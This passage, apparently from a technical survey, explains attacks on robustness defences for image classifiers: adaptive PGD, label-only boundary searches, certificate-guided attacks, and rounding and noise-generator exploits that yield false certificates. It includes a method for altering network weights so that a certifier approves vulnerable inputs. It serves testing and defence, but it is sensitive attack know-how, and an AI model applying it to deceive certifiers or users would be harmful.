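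Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already broken the defence. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. To smooth out the jumps, they then averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0%. With adversarial training added to the defence, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. The attack needed about two million evaluations per image, so even a deterministic defence can be laborious to test.

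The grid search can reveal vulnerable images without a purpose-built attack. Lucas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 and counted an image as vulnerable if any of their methods found an adversarial example for it. The table shows the share of vulnerable images for which each method found an adversarial example, across all the subspaces tested.

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
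| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but on the defended network it missed some even with twenty. The overall gap between the grid's 95% and PGD's 91% is small, and more starts might close it, but the results varied with the number of directions. In two directions, PGD with twenty starts found 96% and the grid found 91%, but in six directions the grid found all the known vulnerable images and PGD found only 83%. Random restarts can make up for useless gradients when the search space is small, but they lose that ability as the space grows.

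### What a mismatch proves

If the grid finds an adversarial example where PGD found none, anyone can confirm it by running the model once. The mismatch proves that PGD overestimated robustness in that subspace and suggests that its gradients are unreliable elsewhere too. PGD might still find a different adversarial example for the same image when it can change all 3,072 values. If PGD finds an example and the grid does not, it only means that the grid was too coarse.

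A sweep that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, so that one direction leads to it fastest. A subspace of six directions chosen at random typically contains a direction whose cosine with the fastest one is about

√(6 / 3072) ≈ 0.044

and none that is much better aligned. Within the subspace, the boundary is therefore about 23 times as far away as it is in the fastest direction. With a budget of 0.5, the sweep can find an adversarial example only if the boundary is closer than about 0.022. An attacker who can use every direction would succeed at any distance up to 0.5.

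A tester can make finding an adversarial example more likely by choosing directions that fool a similar network, or directions towards images of other classes. The sweep would still leave out almost all the permitted images, so it is best used to check another attack.

### Attacks that see only labels

The same repeatability lets a tester or attacker work without gradients or scores. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as a picture of a dog when the goal is to alter a picture of a cat. It then makes small random changes that tend to bring the image closer to the cat picture, and keeps a change only if the model's answer is still wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that the perturbations it finds are often as small as those from the best white-box attacks, though it makes many more queries. Black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries per image.

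An attacker can follow the decision boundary only by telling which side of it a point is on. For example, the attacker might blend an image of a dog into one of a cat and look for the blend at which the label changes. With a deterministic model, each query can halve the interval to search, so 20 queries locate the change to within a millionth of the distance between the images. If each answer has a 10% chance of being misleading, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 are reliable, and one misleading answer can send the search permanently into the wrong half.

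Near the boundary of a randomised model, the two most likely labels appear almost equally often. If the more common label appears 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 540 queries to identify it with 99% reliability. An attacker who doesn't repeat queries can be misled by a chance error. If the model mislabels the unaltered cat image once in a hundred queries, the attack may soon get a wrong label by chance for an image very close to it and continue from there, although that image almost never fools the model.

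In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common reason that gradient-free attacks failed, though they expected that stronger attacks might change this. Testers who can't use gradient-free attacks may turn to transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on another network and try them on the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a poor replacement and usually can't refute a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy.

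Stable labels give a real attacker the same advantages they give a tester. Anyone with enough queries can follow the decision boundary of a deterministic service, even if it reveals only its labels. Noise computed from a secret key and the image would disrupt this search, but noise generated from one fixed seed for all images would not.

### Attacks guided by certificates

A service that publishes a certified radius with each answer reveals more than the label. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-phase attack that uses these radii.

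In the first phase, the image still has its original label. No adversarial example lies within its certified radius, so the attack steps slightly further than the radius, in the direction that most reduces the top label's lead, and repeats this until the label changes. The second phase starts from the resulting adversarial image. Every image within its certified radius has the same wrong label, so the attack can move back towards the original by almost the full radius and still succeed.

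Suppose the original image is at 0 on a line, the boundary is at 1, and each certificate covers 80% of the distance to the boundary. The attack makes each step 5% longer than the certified radius, with a minimum of 0.05.

| Position | Certified radius | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.840 forwards |
| 0.840 | 0.128 | 0.134 forwards |
| 0.974 | 0.020 | 0.050 forwards |
| 1.024 (wrong label) | 0.020 | 0.019 back |
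| 1.006 (wrong label) | | |

Four steps give a perturbation within 1% of the smallest possible. An attack that always moved by 0.05 would take about 20 steps to reach the boundary.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues tested the attack on networks with randomised smoothing. These are the results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median for each attack covers only the images on which that attack succeeded.

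| Images | Attack | Images fooled | Median L2 perturbation | Excess over certified radius | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks fooled nearly the same share of images, so the 10% reduction in the median perturbation comes from a fair comparison. On ImageNet, the guided attack failed on many more images. Those were probably the harder ones, and leaving them out of the median makes the attack look better than it is.

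Defenders can reply that the attack breaks no guarantee. All the perturbations in the table are larger than the certified radius, and Cullen and colleagues agree that the certificates remain valid. If the attacker's budget is smaller than the radius, publishing the radius doesn't help the attacker. The attack also helps testers, because a successful perturbation limits how far the certificate could be improved. On CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial example typically lies between the certified radius and 1.56 times that radius.

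The experiments also provide little evidence about the harm from publishing certificates. Their attacker could compute gradients and label probabilities, and anyone with the model can calculate its certificates without the developer's help. Publication matters most for attackers who would otherwise see only labels, and the experiments did not measure how much certificates help them.

Cullen and colleagues propose releasing only the predicted label. Withholding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the label probabilities and the noise level can recalculate it. The same applies to a Lipschitz network if its scores are public. Releasing only labels also withholds this information from honest users. An attacker could still train an imitation of the model, but that takes more work.

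A certificate on an incoming image doesn't warn of an attack either. The guided attack searches for adversarial images that have their own certificates, because an uncertified image might prompt an inspection. In their 2025 critique, Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is currently the only dependable signal from a certification scheme, and this attack is designed to avoid that signal.

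### Rounding errors in certificates

A certificate depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic behind it, and computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so a program that adds 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000 gets 0, but it gets 0.01 if it subtracts before adding.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. Their attack first finds the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary. It moves the input in that direction almost exactly as far as the certificate allows, then tries many nearby points whose coordinates differ only in their last digits. If rounding made the computed radius slightly too large, one of these points may lie inside the radius and across the boundary.

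The attack succeeded on over half the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15% for a neural network. For these rates, a perturbation was permitted if its length, as computed by ordinary software, was within the radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true length to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero. Nobody had tampered with the models.

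An attacker gains little from a rounding error in the thirteenth decimal place of a certified radius, since a slightly larger perturbation would have worked anyway. But rounding errors grow with the number of inputs and operations, and Jin and colleagues found that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is unreliable. In some cases, their attack still worked against a radius reduced by 0.1. They instead propose interval arithmetic, in which the program computes a lower and an upper limit for each result, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and certifies only the lower limit of the radius.

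### When the network itself rounds

A certifying program that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds when it classifies an image. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. He found false certificates for three ordinary networks, at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At normal radii, and with pixel values restricted to the usual 256 levels, his search found none.

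He then considered an attacker who supplies the network's weights. Starting from a network for handwritten digits, he added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. The added constants don't affect the network's Lipschitz constant, so the certifier can't detect the problem.

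The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found real adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the approved images. On CIFAR-10, the same trick produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. A developer who certifies a downloaded network without checking its arithmetic is therefore at risk even at ordinary radii.

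Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant and adds an allowance for rounding:

lead of the top label > Lipschitz limit + rounding allowance

The Lipschitz limit is the most that the lead can shrink within the radius in exact arithmetic. The allowance covers rounding errors at the original image and at every other image within the radius. If a developer runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic on the test images before deployment, the measured errors allow a tighter bound. The table gives the share of test images that are both correct and certified for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. (The EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.)

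| Images | Rounding ignored | With allowance | With measured allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certified accuracy, while the EMNIST-ByClass network, which has the same architecture, loses less than a point. The difference comes from the task, because larger inputs lead to a larger rounding allowance. CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small certified radius, so the allowance is about as large as the Lipschitz limit.

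Each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing for the altered networks. Running the deployed network in 64-bit arithmetic removes the loss of certified accuracy but doubles the memory for its weights. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing, a serious limit for large Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format. The method so far covers only simple, fully connected networks.

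Rounding can affect bound propagation more. When Murray adjusted an existing verifier, GPUPoly, to account for most of the rounding in a 32-bit network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%.

### Faulty noise and varying hardware

Sampled certificates have another weak point, the random-number generator. The radius formula for randomised smoothing contains the standard deviation σ of the noise, and the program takes that value on trust. Suppose σ should be 0.5, but an attacker has altered the generator so that the real value is 0.25. For a network with a flat decision boundary 0.5 away from the image, 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the right side. The program puts this share into the formula and certifies a radius of

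0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 1.0

which is twice the true distance to the boundary. More samples would not help, because they would come from the same generator.

Measuring the spread of the noise is easy and would expose this fault. It would not expose a generator that keeps the right average and spread but changes the shape of the distribution. The 2023 paper on randomness standards describes this kind of tampering. A developer can check for it by comparing the whole distribution with the intended one, though a subtle change may take many samples to detect.

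Levine and Feizi's exact smoothing avoids the problem because it draws no sample. Tampering with its stored offsets could reduce accuracy without making a certificate false. To get this protection, the developer must accept a guarantee in the L1 norm.

Even a model without noise may not repeat its answers exactly. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and with some routines the order varies from run to run. A different order can give a different result, as the example with 1,000,000 and 0.01 shows. The effect on an ordinary network is usually tiny, so it can change the label only for images whose top two scores are almost equal. Attacks that follow the decision boundary end up at such images, so a tester should confirm an adversarial example several times, or move it slightly past the boundary, before relying on it.

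An attacker can also exploit the order of addition. Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues, who built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of addition or numerical precision. A tester whose computer adds in a different order from the deployed one would see a normal network. Developers can choose routines that always add in the same order, though these are usually slower, and test on the same hardware and software as the final system. A rounding allowance that held for every order would remove the need for identical hardware, but Murray leaves hardware-specific routines to future work.
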